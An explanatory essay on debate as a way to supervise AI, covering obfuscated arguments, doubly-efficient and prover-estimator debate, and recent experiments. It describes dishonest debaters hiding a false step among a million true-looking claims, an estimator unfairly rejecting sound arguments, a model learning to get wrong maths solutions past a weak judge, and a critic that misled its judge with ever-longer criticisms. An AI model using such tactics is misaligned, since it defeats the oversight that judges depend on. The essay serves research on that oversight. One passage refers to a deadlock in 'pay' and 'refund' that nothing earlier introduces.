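Researchers found the other kind of failure while studying debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. In one version, a debater divides its argument into subclaims and the opponent chooses one to dispute. They then debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a claim the judge can settle directly. If every claim divides in two, 20 rounds lead to one of about a million small claims. The judge needs to check only that one, provided the opponent knew which subclaim to dispute each time.

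Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported tests of this method with people as debaters and judges. The debates were about physics problems, such as one about icebergs. Prospective judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them.

One of the tricks dishonest debaters used was to make claims that were each correct but together suggested a false conclusion, so the opponent had no single claim to dispute. To stop this, the researchers added a question to each round about which conclusion the claims supported, and the opponent could dispute the response.

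Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could write a long argument that both debaters knew had a false conclusion, although neither could find the false step. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. But they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors, so we don't know how well a fresh reader would have done.

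### Why knowing about an error doesn't locate it

We can sometimes prove that a number has factors without finding any. If p is a prime above 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^8050 by 8051 leaves 2,274, so 8051 can't be prime.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8051 is prime, because no number from 2 to 45 divides it and no number from 46 to 89 does. The honest debater knows that one of these subclaims is false. She can try the possible divisors, find that 83 divides 8051, and dispute the second subclaim.

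Barnes and Christiano apply the same argument to RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but no known method can factor it in a reasonable time. The honest debater still knows that one of the two ranges contains a factor, but she can't tell which. If she could always choose the right half, she could find a factor in about a thousand choices.

They also give a way to defend any false conclusion F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that seems about as likely to be true as false. He then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true because its premise is false. He can defend each claim with two more in a similar way, so 20 rounds produce about a million claims,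 only one of which is false.

### Why a sound argument can look the same

Suppose an honest debater defends a true conclusion with a million steps. Her opponent can say that one step must be wrong but he doesn't know which. An honest opponent would say the same about an obfuscated argument. If the judge checks 1,000 steps at random, he'll find no error in the sound argument, and he has only a 0.1% chance of finding the single error in the obfuscated one.

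The honest debater could reply that any mistake in her steps would have been easy for her opponent to find. Barnes and Christiano accept that this might work for RSA-2048, where she can explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. It is less likely to work in physics, where an expert may distrust an approach because of experience with hundreds of similar problems. The expert can't pass that experience on to a judge during a debate.

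Barnes and Christiano looked for other differences, but the honest arguments were also long and depended on nearly every step. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument that is either small enough that a search would find a flaw or robust enough to hold unless it has many flaws.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The second debater reads all of it and names one step it considers wrong. The judge then checks only that step.

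The second debater can always find an error in such an argument, because people can judge every step and the method assumes that the debaters can predict those judgments. The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the number of human judgments stays the same. In the simplest version, where people's judgments never vary, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

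People often disagree, so a second version has the first debater predict how they would answer. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It rejects a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree that the study has a flaw. If its opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people whether the study has a flaw and compares the share who say yes with the predicted share.

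Small errors in these predictions could add up, so the theorem assumes a limit, K, on how many percentage points the final probability can move when people's answers move by one point. The number of human answers required grows with K². The theorem is mainly useful for showing this growth, because even when K is 1, the published protocol would require asking people the same question millions of times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, with different constants, and advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version.

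A bigger limitation is that somebody has to write the complete argument. An AI system that produced a large program would have to document why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any objection.

### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to dividing claims, so that nobody has to write out everything. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, has to say how likely the subclaims are, but doesn't have to find the false one. The debate goes as follows:

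1. The estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Three subclaims have eight combinations.
4. The rules pick one combination at random, using those probabilities, and work out whether the main claim would be true. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error in step 1, and loses points if it was wrong.
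5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the new main claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the last score compares the estimator's probability with that judgment.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can assign a 10% chance to each of the ten cases in which exactly one subclaim is false. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the main claim, which needs all ten, has a 0% chance. The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because, if we had only the ten separate figures of 90% and treated them as independent, the main claim would seem to have a 35% chance.

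The prover now picks a subclaim and challenges the 90% estimate as too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. Otherwise it loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. To gain on average, it would need better information than the estimator has about where the error is.

### When an honest prover can win

A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true, it can report that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. It then rejects a true conclusion, although its probability for each subclaim is off by only ten percentage points.

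The honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, no matter which errors occur together. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

If a claim has three true subclaims and depends on all of them, ρ is 3, because a one-third chance of error in each can be enough to make the claim certainly wrong. If any two would be enough to support the claim, ρ is 1.5, because each subclaim would need a two-thirds chance of error for the same result.

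This difference grows quickly with the number of levels. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. With ten levels, that means 59,049 debates if every subclaim is necessary and about 58 if two out of three are enough. The complete argument has 59,049 claims at the lowest level, so when every subclaim is necessary, debate saves little or nothing over checking them all.

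The main theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover that knows the answers and has a stable argument earns at least a certain average reward, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to about that amount times the share of questions it answers correctly. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore earn only about 60% of the full reward, and successful training should push it towards correct answers. The drawback is that the protocol also rejects true conclusions for which the prover has only unstable arguments.

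These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about any particular one. They also assume that people judge the simplest claims correctly. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor that reaches about a billion when a claim has ten subclaims, so each claim has to divide into only a few. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists by constructing it using the correct answers. Nobody has those in practice, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

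In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in this theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

### What researchers have tested

Only one of these tests, Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), used the prover–estimator method, and it failed to train either side. It used small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long passages. The estimator didn't become reliably better at judging subclaims, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, but their models were weak and their debates shallow, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. They also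 didn't test obfuscation.

A simpler kind of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to get wrong ones accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%. The critic could also mislead the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words.

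Debate has also helped people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the participants started out with a mistaken general belief about their topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose the right answer 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 became more accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4 apparently became less accurate.

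Each debater in that experiment had three turns of up to 100 words, which leaves little room to hide a false step among thousands of others. None of these experiments shows whether debate can expose an obfuscated argument.

### Why formal proofs are different

An obfuscated argument depends on claims that nobody can settle. Lean's kernel can't settle them either, but it only has to check whether each step of a proof follows from the rules, which it can always do. A dishonest debater who claimed in Lean that no number in a certain range divides RSA-2048 would have to prove it, and no valid proof would exist if the range contained a factor.

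One invalid step among a million is enough to invalidate a formal proof, but the kernel checks every step, so any remaining error must be in the statement, the definitions or the checker. The deadlock is one such error. A valid proof that `pay` and `refund` meet their contracts would not reveal the deadlock, because neither contract requires the routine to finish.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates could use Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. The claim that a drug is safe, for example, rests partly on statistics that Lean could check and partly on judgments about how well researchers ran their trials.

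Readers of an argument that can't be formalised should ask how many of its steps could be wrong before the conclusion fails. If one wrong step is enough, somebody has to be able to check every step, and an expert's failure to find an error in a long argument is only weak evidence that there isn't one. A conclusion with several lines of evidence can survive a few undetected mistakes if those lines are independent. Three hundred studies that rely on the same faulty measurement are not independent, and they can all be wrong together.

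A long mathematical proof in ordinary prose is a particularly bad case for debate because it usually depends on every step. But people and AI systems can formalise such a proof, as long as the formal version follows the same argument.
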